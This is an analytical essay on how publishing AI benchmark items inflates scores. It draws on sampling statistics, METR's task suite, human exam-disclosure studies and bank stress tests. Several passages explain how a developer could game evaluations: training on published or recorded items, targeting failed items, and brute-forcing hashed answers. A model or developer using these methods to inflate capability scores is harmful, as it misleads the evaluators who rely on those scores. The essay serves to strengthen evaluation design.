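Domain-sampling theory, a basic idea in psychometrics, treats a test as a random sample from all the items that could have been in it. A model's true domain score, t, is the proportion of the whole domain that it would get right. Nobody can run the whole domain, so the evaluator runs n items and uses the proportion correct as an estimate. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error, called the standard error, is

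SE = √(t(1 − t)/n)

With t = 0.4 and 100 items, this is about 0.05. If the evaluator repeated the test with many different draws, about two thirds of the scores would fall between 0.35 and 0.45.

Now suppose that the model has already learned the answers to a share m of the draw. It gets those right, and gets the rest right at its usual rate, so its expected score is

m + (1 − m)t = t + (1 − t)m

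The last term, (1 − t)m, is the score inflation. With t = 0.4 and m = 0.1, the expected score is 0.46. The rise of 0.06 is hardly larger than the standard error, so an evaluator could not tell it from luck in a single result. To detect it by comparing published items with fresh ones, the evaluator would need around 540 of each for the gap to be twice its standard error. At m = 1, the expected score is 1 whatever the model's true ability. The standard error calculated from that score is zero, so the result looks perfectly precise even though it contains no information about t.

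The formula assumes that the learned items are a random selection. A developer with the whole pool could find out which items its model fails and train only on those. Every learned item then adds to the score, so learning a tenth of the pool raises it from 0.4 to 0.5.

Statisticians adjust the standard error when a sample is a large part of a finite pool. With N items in the pool, it becomes

SE = √(t(1 − t)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

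where t is now the model's score on the whole pool. For 100 items from a pool of 1,000, the correction reduces the error only from 0.049 to 0.046. For 500 items it reduces it from 0.022 to 0.015, and for all 1,000 the error is zero, because there is nothing left to sample.

This extra precision applies only to the pool. An evaluator that runs all 1,000 items knows exactly how the model does on them, but if those items are a random sample of the domain, the model's domain score still has a standard error of about 0.015. Experts also write items about the mistakes they know, in the kinds of program they find easy to build, rather than sampling at random, and neither formula includes the resulting bias.

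### How large the pool must be

If the evaluator publishes every item with its answer, no practical pool size is enough by itself. The developer can train on all the items, and m approaches 1 whether there are 600 or 60,000. A larger pool helps only when something limits how many items the developer can learn.

One limit is exposure. Suppose the evaluator keeps its 600 programs unpublished and draws 60 for each test, but the developer records every program that its models face. After r tests it has seen on average a share

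1 − (1 − n/N)ʳ

of the pool. That is 10% after one test, 41% after five and 65% after ten. If the developer uses what it has recorded, a model with a true score of 0.4 can expect about 0.65 in the sixth test. To keep the share below 10% after ten tests, the evaluator would need about 5,700 programs, or it would have to keep adding new ones and retiring the old.

If the evaluator publishes the programs without their hidden words, another limit is how hard the answers are to find. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a version of this for sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism. The evaluator publishes each question with a hash of the answer, which is a short fingerprint that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't easily turn back into the text. Anyone can check an answer by calculating its hash and comparing it with the published one. This doesn't protect four-choice questions,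 because the developer can hash all four options and see which one matches. Even when answers are long, a developer can let its model try many times, use the hash to find the correct attempts, and train on them.

Suppose the developer can afford to solve L items and chooses them at random. To keep inflation below a tolerance d, the pool needs at least

N = (1 − t)L/d

items. If the developer can solve 600, t is 0.4 and the evaluator tolerates an inflation of 0.02, the pool needs 18,000 items. If the developer solves only items that its model fails, it needs 30,000. The calculation also assumes that solving 600 teaches the model nothing about the others. If it does teach the model something, part of that may be real skill.

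*BeyondBench* (2025), a framework for testing reasoning, instead calculates the chance that at least one test item was in the training data by accident. Suppose a test uses 50 of a million possible items, and the training data contain 10,000 picked at random. The chance of at least one overlap is 39%, but on average the model has seen only about 1% of the test, which would raise a true score of 0.4 by about 0.006. A developer that trains on the pool on purpose is a much bigger problem than a few accidental overlaps, but the formula doesn't cover that case because it assumes random picks.

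### Items from templates

Thirty thousand web programs are too many to write by hand. Psychometricians have a method called automatic item generation, in which an expert writes a template and a computer fills in the gaps. Some gaps hold radicals, which are features that should affect an item's difficulty, and others hold incidentals, which are details that shouldn't.

In the invented example, a template might produce a small online shop that doesn't check whether a customer may see an order. The computer chooses among 200 kinds of shop, 50 sets of variable names, 20 code layouts and five places for the missing check, which gives a million possible programs. The missing check might be easy to find in four of those places and hard to find in the fifth, so its place is a radical, while the kind of shop is an incidental.

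A model trained on thousands of these programs can score higher on the test without having seen the programs in it. It may learn to look for missing permission checks, which is at least part of the skill the evaluator wants to measure. It may also learn that the faulty function is always the shortest, or that the mistake is always in one of five places. Such shortcuts raise the score on all million programs but don't help on any other task. Comparing original and altered items, as Angulo and colleagues propose, catches a shortcut only if the alterations break it. Renaming the variables, for example, would still leave the faulty function the shortest.

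*CoEval* tested whether its generated items were new by comparing 400 of them with 491 items from five public benchmarks. No sequence of 13 words appeared in both sets. This rules out copying from those 491 items, which are a tiny part of models' training data, but it can't detect a common pattern. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found signs of one. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to reconstruct the wording of wrong answer options, which should be possible only for a model that has memorised the question. The models got far fewer options right on newly generated questions than on older benchmarks. The new questions couldn't have been in the training data, so the researchers suspect that the correct guesses came from a pattern in some of them.

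Templates also make a test less precise than its number of items suggests. Suppose the evaluator draws 60 programs, ten from each of six templates. A model that solves one program from a template will probably solve the others. If the correlation between results from the same template is ρ, the 60 programs are worth only

60/(1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5 that is about 11, and for a model that solves half the programs the standard error rises from 0.065 to 0.15. More programs from the same six templates would hardly help. The evaluator needs more templates, so when judging a generated pool it's more useful to know how many templates there are than how many items. Keeping some of the templates unpublished would also show whether a model's skill extends beyond the published ones.

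### When an item takes a day

Multiple-choice questions are short and a computer can mark them, so large pools are at least feasible. But many of the most worrying capabilities appear only in long tasks, where an AI agent has to plan, run programs and recover from its own mistakes. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) measures these capabilities by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or let a model earn the points without doing the work.

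Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR normally pays skilled professionals to attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. Timing a pool of 1,000 eight-hour tasks this way, with three successful attempts at each, would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of work for one person, not counting failed attempts or the time spent writing the tasks.

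Drawing tasks at random from a pool of 31 hides very little. A developer that could read the whole pool would have only 31 tasks to prepare for, even though there are about 44 million ways to draw ten of them. The scores would be imprecise even without any gaming. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is 0.09 with 31 tasks and 0.22 with five.

Running each task several times reduces uncertainty only modestly. METR runs each task six times and reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the 31 long tasks divided in the same way, and the agent succeeded at the mixed ones about half the time, the standard error of its success rate would fall from 0.09 with one run to 0.076 with six and 0.073 with unlimited runs. Most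 of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and only new tasks can reduce that part.

METR's expansion shows how much the selection of tasks matters. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. Both GPT-5 figures predate a statistical correction that METR made in March 2026. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Domain-sampling theory requires such a rule because a sample can only represent a defined domain.

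Two forum posts say METR has too few tasks of the lengths that would be most informative. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes, so those tasks provide almost no information about it. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the models it discusses, so one or two extra successes noticeably change a model's time horizon. Most of the 14 were security exercises or machine-learning tasks, and the post argues that a company could commission similar ones for training without ever seeing METR's, which would be domain-level gaming.

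Replacing a used task with an equivalent one is difficult as well. METR labels tasks by how long they take people, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as human time increases from two minutes to 30, then rises steadily. Two tasks that take a person equally long may therefore differ in difficulty for a model, and an evaluator would need to try a replacement on several models before relying on it.

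By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. In November it released an update with much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review account. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. So it may be some time before evaluators can generate long tasks as cheaply as short ones. Until then, they have a much better reason to seal long tasks than multiple-choice questions, because each long task is expensive to make and publishing it could make it unusable in later tests.

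### Proving that the draw was random

A developer that gets a bad result may suspect the evaluator of picking items it knew the model would fail. An evaluator could do this with a selection that looks random to an outsider. Suppose it knows from an earlier version which of the 600 programs a model can solve, and that the model solves half of them. If the evaluator privately makes 1,000 random draws of 60 programs and keeps the one with the worst score, it can expect a score around 0.3 instead of 0.5.

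The evaluator can rule this out by committing to the draw in advance:

1. It numbers the items and publishes a hash of the complete pool, including answers and scoring rules. If it later changes a single character, the hash won't match.
2. It publishes the program that turns a random number into a list of items, with any rule such as "ten from each kind of mistake".
3. It chooses a long secret number and publishes the hash of that number.
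4. It names a future public event that will produce another random number outside its control, such as a particular lottery draw.
5. The developer hands in a frozen model before that event.
6. After the event, the evaluator combines the two numbers, runs the program and gives the test.
7. It then reveals the secret number, and anyone can check it against the hash and repeat the draw.

The lottery prevents the evaluator from trying draws until it finds one it likes, because the evaluator has to fix its own number before the lottery result is known. The developer can't work out the draw from the lottery result alone, because the evaluator's number is still secret. If the pool is unpublished, outsiders can check which item numbers came up but not what the items were, so an auditor would have to compare the items with the hash. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes part of this procedure for a shared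 testing body, whose members would commit to hashes of tests and answers before publishing them. This would fix the content of a test but not the selection of items.

An evaluator could still cancel a test when it dislikes the draw and start again with new numbers. It should therefore announce each test in advance and account publicly for every one it abandons. The draw must also give every item its intended chance of selection. Swire recalls that the German operators of the Enigma cipher machine avoided swapping a letter for its neighbour because that seemed too easy to guess, which left the Allies with fewer combinations to test. Similarly, if an evaluator quietly leaves out its 200 oddest programs, a developer that notices has only the other 400 to learn.

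## What happened when human exams published their questions?

Examiners have argued for decades about whether to publish questions from human exams, and some have tried both publishing them and keeping them secret. Evaluators can use the results to learn which kinds of disclosure change scores, but not to predict how far an AI model's score will rise, because people take much longer than models to memorise answers. The effect on scores depends mostly on whether examiners reuse the published questions.

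### The truth-in-testing laws

In the late 1970s, American consumer and civil-rights groups campaigned for laws that would let students see the questions and answers from admission tests. Park and Yang (2015), in *Three controversies over item disclosure in medical licensure examinations*, count about 90 of these "truth in testing" bills between 1977 and 1983. Only California and New York passed theirs, in 1978 and 1979.

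The New York law covers tests that students pay for and that colleges and professional schools use for admission, such as the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT). Under its basic rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, the testing company must file every question that counted towards the score, with the answers and the scoring rules, within 30 days of releasing the results. Students can also order a copy of the questions and their own answers. Questions that don't count towards the score are exempt, so companies could still use secret ones to compare versions of a test.

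New York students therefore saw the questions only after the exam. But coaching companies could get them too, so a testing company had to write a new version for each date if it wanted the questions to be new to everyone. In 1990 the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, said that replacing one version cost more than $300,000 (Walsh, 1990, *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law*). The Board offered the test on four dates a year in New York and six elsewhere, and blamed the law for the difference. A campaigner replied that the companies had cut the dates to punish the state. The Board was suing New York at the time, so it had reason to stress its costs. Park and Yang write that the expense was far lower than expected, and that publishing tests increased the companies' income.

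Disclosure exposed some mistakes. FairTest, a group that campaigned for openness, counted hundreds of challenges to questions written by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the SAT. According to *New York Test-Disclosure Law Illegal, Judge Rules* (Walsh, 1990), about a dozen succeeded, and four of those led to an exam being rescored. The president of ETS reported four errors on the SAT and its practice version between 1980 and 1985, two of which required rescoring.

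*Student Characteristics and the Use of the SAT Test Disclosure Materials* (Holland, Lockheed and Nemceff, 1982) found that only 4.77% of the people who took the SAT in New York on three dates in 1980 ordered the disclosed test material. They came from wealthier and better-educated families than the other test-takers and had done better at school. An evaluator can't assume that AI developers would also ignore a published test, because reading one takes them almost no effort or money.

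New York has since relaxed the law. If the College Board gives the SAT on seven or more dates a year, it has to publish only four versions. The medical colleges' association, which had argued in court that disclosure would exhaust a finite supply of usable questions, has to file one version of its admission test every four years. When tests moved to computers, the legislature also made rules for item pools. By September 1996, companies had to file the entire pool they were using in December 1994, which gave them 21 months to replace it. From the pools they used in 1996, they had to file only as many questions as one paper test contains.

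### New questions after every exam

If an examiner publishes each test after using it and then writes a new one, students might still learn something useful from the old questions. This is hard to measure because people usually improve when they resit an exam. Health Education England, which oversaw the training of England's health workers, put the improvement at up to 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations. It attributed this to candidates knowing the material better, being more familiar with the test, and, for some, having been unlucky the first time. A study of disclosure therefore needs a comparison group that also sits the exam twice.

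*Test Disclosure and Retest Performance on the Scholastic Aptitude Test* (Stricker, 1982) compared three random samples of New York students who took the SAT in May 1981 and a different version that October. Two of the groups received the published material for the May test, one with a neutral letter and the other with a letter encouraging them to use it. The control group received nothing. In October the three groups had similar scores, which were about equally stable and predicted other measures of achievement about equally well. Many students may never have opened the material, but Stricker also found no difference in the subgroups most likely to have used it.

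In 2012, South Korea's national medical licensing board also began publishing every question and answer after each exam, and stopped reusing questions. *Effects of test item disclosure on medical licensing examination* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2017) compared the three exams before the change with the three after it, covering 20,455 test takers in all. The pass rate rose from 95.0% to 96.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average question was about as hard as before, with 75% of candidates answering correctly before the change and 76% after it.

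The Korean comparison can't rule out a small effect, because it covers only six exams and the pass rate had already varied between 93.6% and 97.0% in the three years before disclosure. Yang and colleagues estimate that disclosure raised the average score by 1.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Disclosure also requires the board to write at least 400 new questions a year. According to *The legality and appropriateness of keeping Korean Medical Licensing Examination items confidential*, the board moved the exam to computers in 2022 and is considering an adaptive version, in which the computer chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Adaptive exams usually need a large bank of questions whose difficulty is known from earlier use, which is hard to build from questions that candidates have already read.

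Both studies suggest that publishing used questions has little effect on later scores if the later questions are new. Neither shows what happens when someone studies thousands of old questions for shared patterns. A student can find few such patterns in one old SAT, but a developer can train a model on every test an evaluator has published.

### The same questions again

When examiners reuse published questions, scores rise. In *Effects of Item Disclosure on TOEFL Performance*, Angelis, Hale and Thibodeau (1980) studied how students perform on the Test of English as a Foreign Language when they can read some of its questions beforehand. Some students received six complete versions of the test to study and others received 12. Teachers went through some of these in class.

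Disclosure raised scores on every type of question and in each of the three main language groups. Scores rose even on versions that the class had not discussed, so the students had apparently studied those by themselves. The effect was larger with six versions than with 12. Judging by their answers to a questionnaire, the students seem to have spent about the same total time studying in both cases, which would mean that those with 12 versions spent half as long on each. The larger pool reduced the effect because the students' time was limited.

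The most detailed evidence on reuse comes from the Charité, a medical school in Berlin. Until 2017 the school collected all its exam papers and kept the answers secret. From that autumn students could take their papers home, and the school put the answers online. It kept reusing questions, drawing up to 80% of each exam at random from old questions, so the share of questions that students could already have read rose from zero in autumn 2017 to 48.4% in autumn 2019.

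*Feedback, fairness, and validity* (2022) covers 199 of these exams and 10,148 questions. It sorts the questions into new ones, reused ones that the school had published, and reused ones that it had never published because it last used them before the change. For the reused questions, the researchers also looked up how students had done when each question was new.

| Questions | Average share of students answering correctly | Change since the question was new |
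|---|---|---|
| New | 66% | – |
| Reused, not published | 71% | −1 point |
| Reused after publication | 83% | +11 points |

Scores were 17 points higher on published questions than on new ones, but that gap overstates the effect of publication. Reused questions, published or unpublished, must have started at around 72%, so the school had chosen to reuse questions that were easier than average. The better estimate is the 11-point rise in scores on published questions since their first use. Scores on unpublished questions did not rise, which also suggests that the school had kept those questions fairly secret.

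If 28% of answers were wrong when the questions were new and 17% were wrong after publication, students had learned the answers to about two in five of the questions they would otherwise have missed. Each exam draws on roughly 2,000 possible questions, which is too many for most students to memorise, but a large AI model could memorise them.

The published questions were slightly better than new ones at separating strong students from weak ones. The correlation between answering a question correctly and doing well in the whole exam was 0.25 for published questions and 0.20 for new ones. The researchers suggest that strong students may be able to memorise more. So the exam still ranked students in roughly the right order, but a given score no longer represented the same knowledge. An 11-point rise on half the questions adds about five points to the average score, so a student who knew enough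 for 57% could now reach the pass mark of 60%. The Charité adjusts its grades automatically, so its pass rates barely changed. An evaluator that compares an AI model's score with a fixed danger threshold has no such adjustment, so it needs accurate scores as well as an accurate ranking.

### Why some studies find no effect of reuse

In 2009 T. J. Wood found that people retaking a Medical Council of Canada exam did no better on questions they had answered before than on other questions. This may differ from the Berlin results because Wood's candidates had only seen the questions in an earlier sitting and had no copy to take home, while students at the Charité could study the full text and correct answers for as long as they liked. Unless Wood's candidates looked up the answers afterwards, they didn't know which of their own were wrong, and a candidate who remembers a question may well give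 the same wrong answer again. Wood's study was also small, with 130 people and 26 reused questions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A larger group of secret questions, from the British exam for hospital physicians, the MRCP(UK), gave a similar result. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* reports on questions that the examiners had used two or three times. The questions should have become easier with each use if candidates were passing them on, but none of the changes in difficulty was statistically significant.

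Secrecy doesn't always work this well. A medical school in Canada used 1,629 questions up to four times over five years without publishing them, and the questions became easier with each use. *Re-using questions in classroom-based assessment* still describes reuse as practical if a school limits how many times it reuses a question. Students at one medical school see each other every day, so they have more chances to pass questions on than candidates for a national exam do.

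The results from Wood and the MRCP(UK) give evaluators of AI models little reassurance. A developer that records the questions its models face can work out the answers later, so it is much more like the students in Berlin than Wood's candidates.

### Questions that pass by word of mouth

Employers often use the same test for years, so applicants can ask earlier applicants what was in it. *Test Coaching on Assessments of Cognitive Constructs* (Do, 2010) measured how much a short conversation helps. In the study, 400 psychology students at the University of Illinois took two versions of a real employment test, each with 15 verbal and 15 numerical questions. Between the two versions, 247 of the students talked in groups of two to six for about five minutes. About half of each discussion group had started with each version, so most of these students could hear about the questions they would see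 next. The other 153 students took both versions without talking.

On the second test, the students who had talked scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than those who had not (0.51 on the verbal questions and 0.27 on the numerical ones). These figures overstate the benefit of talking, for two reasons. The students who talked had already scored about one point higher on the first test, and the others' scores fell by about 0.8 points on the second, possibly because they were tired. The students who talked improved by only about half a point out of 30. Comparing each student's change between the tests gives an effect of 0.34 standard deviations overall and 0.32 on the verbal questions, with no reliable effect on the numerical ones. The students were already getting nearly 14 of the 15 numerical questions right, so they had little room to improve.

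People who organise can learn much more about an exam than they would from a five-minute chat. Kaplan, a coaching company, once sent 20 people to take the computerised Graduate Record Examination and reconstructed a large part of it from their memories, according to Do. He also cites a 2004 study of websites that collect questions from computer-industry certification exams, which found that the questions were surprisingly accurate and that most of the item bank was available after about eight months. A developer that records each draw from an unpublished pool can piece the pool together in the same way.

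### How leaked questions distort everyone's scores

When some test-takers know the answers in advance, the scores of those who don't can change too, because examiners adjust scores to make different versions of a test comparable.

A common method is to include some questions, called anchors, in both versions. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions are anchors. Last year's candidates averaged 60 on the whole test and 12 on the anchors. If this year's candidates also average 12 on the anchors but 57 overall, the examiner concludes that they are as able as last year's and that the new version is three points harder, so it adds three points to each of their scores.

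Now suppose that the two versions are equally hard and the two groups equally able, but some of this year's candidates have learned the answers to a few anchors. This raises the group's average from 12 to 13 on the anchors and from 60 to 61 overall. From past results, the examiner expects a group that is one point better on the anchors to be about four points better overall. This group is only one point better overall, so the new version looks three points harder, and the examiner adds three points to everyone's score. A candidate who scored 60 without seeing any leaked questions now has 63.

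If the leaked questions are not anchors, the error is in the opposite direction. The group's average total rises to 61 while its anchor average stays at 12, so the new version looks one point too easy. The examiner subtracts a point from everyone's score, and an honest candidate who scored 60 ends up with 59.

Gilmer (1989), in *The Effects of Test Disclosure on Equated Scores and Pass Rates*, simulated leaks of this kind for an adjustment method called Tucker linear equating. He replaced some of the candidates' answers with correct ones, as if those candidates had seen the questions. His ten conditions varied in how many questions leaked, how hard they were, whether they were anchors, how many candidates had seen them and how able those candidates were. The effects depended on which questions leaked. Yang and colleagues report that disclosure raised the pass rate by about 10% in Gilmer's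 simulations, but that figure depends on how many correct answers he inserted, so it doesn't predict the effect on any particular exam.

The problem could also arise in AI evaluations that use anchors, as *FUSE* does. If one developer trained on the anchors, an adjustment based on its models could make new questions look harder than they are and raise other developers' scores too. On a test of dangerous capabilities, those developers might have to add safeguards that their models don't need. Anchors are therefore the questions an evaluator has most reason to keep secret. New York's lawmakers seem to have recognised this when they exempted questions that don't count towards the score from disclosure.

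### Assuming that every published answer is known

In the 1990s ETS began offering some tests on almost any day of the year. This required a very large number of questions, so ETS considered reusing published ones. Stocking, Ward and Potenza (1997) tested the idea by simulation in *Simulating the Use of Disclosed Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*. They assumed the worst case, that candidates would answer every published question correctly, and looked for ways of building the question pool and the test that would keep the effect on scores small. Some of the designs they tried had negligible effects.

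The old simulation's assumption is far too pessimistic for people. Students at the Charité got 17% of the published questions wrong even though the answers were online. But the assumption may be close to the truth for a model that has trained on the answers, which makes the simulation more relevant to AI than most studies of real candidates.

It works because the examiner controls how many published questions appear in each test. In the invented security test, suppose the evaluator publishes some of its programs and limits each draw of 60 to at most three of them. A model that would normally solve 40% of the programs can gain at most three points out of 60, even if it would have failed all three without training. On average it gains 1.8, because it would have solved some of them anyway. This raises the share of programs it solves by 0.03, well below the random error of about 0.06 in a test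 of 60. The evaluator can therefore publish real examples from its pool and still know the most they can inflate the score.

In an adaptive test, a candidate who answers a published question correctly gets harder questions next. If those are unpublished, wrong answers will bring the estimate of their ability back down. If they are published too, the estimate keeps rising. The designer therefore has to limit published questions at every level of difficulty, not only in the pool as a whole.

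### Measuring inflation with a second test

The comparison at the Charité measures how much better students do on a question they have already read, so it reveals item-level gaming but not domain-level gaming, such as neglecting subjects that the exam never covers.

Educational researchers such as Koretz check whether higher scores reflect real learning by comparing two tests of the same subject. The high-stakes test decides something important, such as whether a school keeps its funding, while nobody has much reason to prepare for the low-stakes test. If pupils have learned more mathematics, their scores should rise on both. If teachers have only taught the topics and question formats of the high-stakes test, most of the rise will be on that test.

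The two tests usually have different scales, so researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores on that test. Suppose that over four years pupils gain 0.5 standard deviations on the high-stakes test and 0.2 on the low-stakes one. About 0.2 of the high-stakes gain is then real improvement in the subject as a whole, and the remaining 0.3 is score inflation.

In 2000 Klein and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compared Texan pupils' scores on the state test, which had serious consequences for schools, with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes test that samples pupils across the country. Scores had risen much faster on the state test. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour had shrunk a great deal on the state test but had grown slightly on the national one.

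To tell how much each kind of gaming contributed to a gap between two gains, researchers need a third set of questions, written to the same specification as the high-stakes test but new to everyone. Suppose the pupils who gained 0.5 on the high-stakes test gain 0.4 on these fresh questions and 0.2 on the low-stakes test. The 0.1 that disappears on the fresh questions is item-level inflation, since only the particular questions have changed. The further 0.2 that disappears on the low-stakes test is domain-level inflation, because the pupils improved more at what the specification describes than at the rest of the subject. A state that writes new questions every year will have little item-level inflation, so most of any gap will be domain-level.

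The method depends on the two tests covering the same subject. If the state decides to teach more statistics and the low-stakes national test contains very little, pupils may learn a lot of statistics that the national test misses, and a researcher would wrongly count that learning as inflation. The method also overstates inflation if pupils try less hard on the national test each year, because their gains on it will be too small. Low effort that stays constant doesn't distort the comparison, because it affects the first year's scores as much as the last year's.

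The second test also has to stay unimportant to the people taking it. If Texas had started rewarding schools for their results on the national test, teachers would have had a reason to prepare pupils for that test too, and researchers would have needed another test to check the results.

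## What happened when regulators published their tests?

Companies that have to pass a regulator's test resemble AI developers more closely than students do. There are only a few of them. The Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, tested just 32 banks in 2026. These companies take much the same test every year and can pay specialists to study it. They can also change what is being tested, as when a bank sells one kind of loan and buys another, or a carmaker retunes an engine. *Transparent stress tests?*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, calls financial regulation an arms race in which the banks have more resources than the regulators.

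When regulators publish a bank stress test, they release a scenario, such as a deep recession, and a formula that predicts a bank's losses from its assets. This gives banks no answers to memorise. A bank that responds by buying assets that would hold their value in a recession is actually safer. It games the test only if it buys assets whose losses the formula underestimates, which is closer to domain-level gaming than to training on particular items.

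### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American home loans from lenders or guarantee them against default. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion in mortgages. A 1992 law created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to design a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions. The law also required OFHEO to disclose its model, so the agency published the scenarios, the equations and every estimated parameter in the government's official journal.

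The test took almost a decade to build and came into force in 2002. In all 24 quarters that it ran, both companies reported more capital than it required. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually paid $187.5 billion to support them.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. They first gave OFHEO's model the true path of house prices and interest rates, so that an inaccurate scenario could not explain any errors. For both 2007 and 2008, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default over two years. The actual rates were about 2% for 2007 and 2.5% for 2008.

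OFHEO estimated its model's parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them. In the old data, people who borrowed over 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed under 60%, but in data from 2001 to 2008 they were 16 times as likely. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter with recent loans, its errors after 2006 fell by about half.

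They then asked when each version of the test would have shown that the companies needed more than the legal minimum capital for guarantees, which was 0.45% of the loans' value.

| Version of the test | Required capital first exceeds 0.45% |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's original model | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables such as local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 |
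| The same, with the real fall in house prices as its scenario | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The last row shows how much the scenario mattered. In OFHEO's scenario, house prices rose slightly for two and a half years and then fell 11% from their peak, while the actual fall was 18%. Frame and colleagues criticise OFHEO for assuming the initial rise, because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, but they don't blame it for failing to foresee such a large fall.

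The test also covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so even the best version in the table would have shown plenty of capital until shortly before the trouble began.

### Whether disclosure was to blame

Frame and colleagues measured how much harm the outdated model did, but they didn't establish why OFHEO left it unchanged. They offer disclosure as "one potential reason", since OFHEO would have had to go through a cumbersome public procedure to make any major change. In their conclusion, which Money and Banking quotes, they also mention legal limits on the scenarios and the two companies' political power. An earlier draft was titled *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), but the 2015 version dropped disclosure from the title. Disclosure didn't prevent every change, since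 OFHEO published technical amendments to the rule in December 2006.

The study doesn't show that the companies gamed anything, although Money and Banking cites the case as evidence that gaming is normal. If the companies had used the published formula to find loans that were riskier than they looked, the extra risk should have been in features that the formula left out, such as poor credit scores or missing proof of income. The companies bought more loans without full proof of income during the boom, as did the rest of the market, but adding credit scores and proof of income to the model made no significant difference to its forecasts. Adding local unemployment and more detailed house prices improved the forecasts far more.

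The companies also had little reason to game this test, because a separate rule required more capital than the test did. From 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's requirement under the stress test stayed below 2%, while the minimum under the separate rule was between 3% and 4.5%.

The case is decent evidence that an outdated test can miss a disaster, but only weak evidence that disclosure caused the problem. It does suggest that openness has a drawback besides cheating. If an evaluator of AI models has to publish and defend every change to a test before using it, the test may fall behind the models.

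### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The Federal Reserve (Fed) stress-tested the 19 largest American banks in 2009, during the financial crisis, and later made the test annual. Since 2020 the result has set part of each large bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The buffer is the drop in the bank's capital ratio from the start of the test scenario to the ratio's lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of those assets, the buffer is 3.5%.

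For years the Fed published each year's scenario but only limited information about its models. The timing also gave some protection, because the Fed tested each bank's balance sheet as it stood on 31 December and published the scenario by 15 February, when the bank could no longer rearrange those assets. Money and Banking compares the Fed to professors who hand out past exams but not the next one.

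The banks complained that their requirements moved unpredictably from year to year. A bank could ask the Fed to reconsider its buffer, but it is hard to dispute a calculation without seeing it. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, had argued that the models and scenarios are in effect rules, and that the law requires agencies to publish proposed rules for comment. In December 2024, trade groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed for more transparency and a say in the process.

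That month the Fed had announced that it would change course, and in October 2025 it set out how in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). It would publish full documentation of the models every year and invite comments on major changes to them and on each year's scenarios. The Fed argued that banks would then understand how much capital each line of business needs, plan further ahead and perhaps lend more.

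The proposal kept one part of the old protection, since a bank would still have to fix its position before seeing that year's scenario. The test would use balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December to leave time for comments (Federal Reserve staff memo, 2025), and the Fed would publish the draft scenarios by 15 October, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). But a bank could study the models all year and guess much of the scenario from the Fed's published guidelines.

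### The critics' case

Michael Barr (2025), a member of the Fed's own board, raised the most detailed objections in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expected banks to move into riskier assets wherever the published models underestimate the losses. Leitner and Williams's model predicts this behaviour when a regulator reveals its estimates.

Suppose the published model predicts that two kinds of business loan would each lose 4% in a recession. A bank estimates from its own records that the first kind would lose 3% and the second, which pays more interest, would lose 8%. The bank can move $10 billion from the first kind to the second without changing its test result, although its likely loss on that money in a real recession rises from $300 million to $800 million.

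Since all banks can read the same published models, Barr warned that they could concentrate in whatever assets the models rate favourably, so that one mistake in a model would hurt many banks at once. He also feared that banks would put less work into their own risk models, leaving the Fed's as the only serious attempt to measure some dangers. An AI evaluator could face a similar problem if developers stopped looking for dangers outside a published test.

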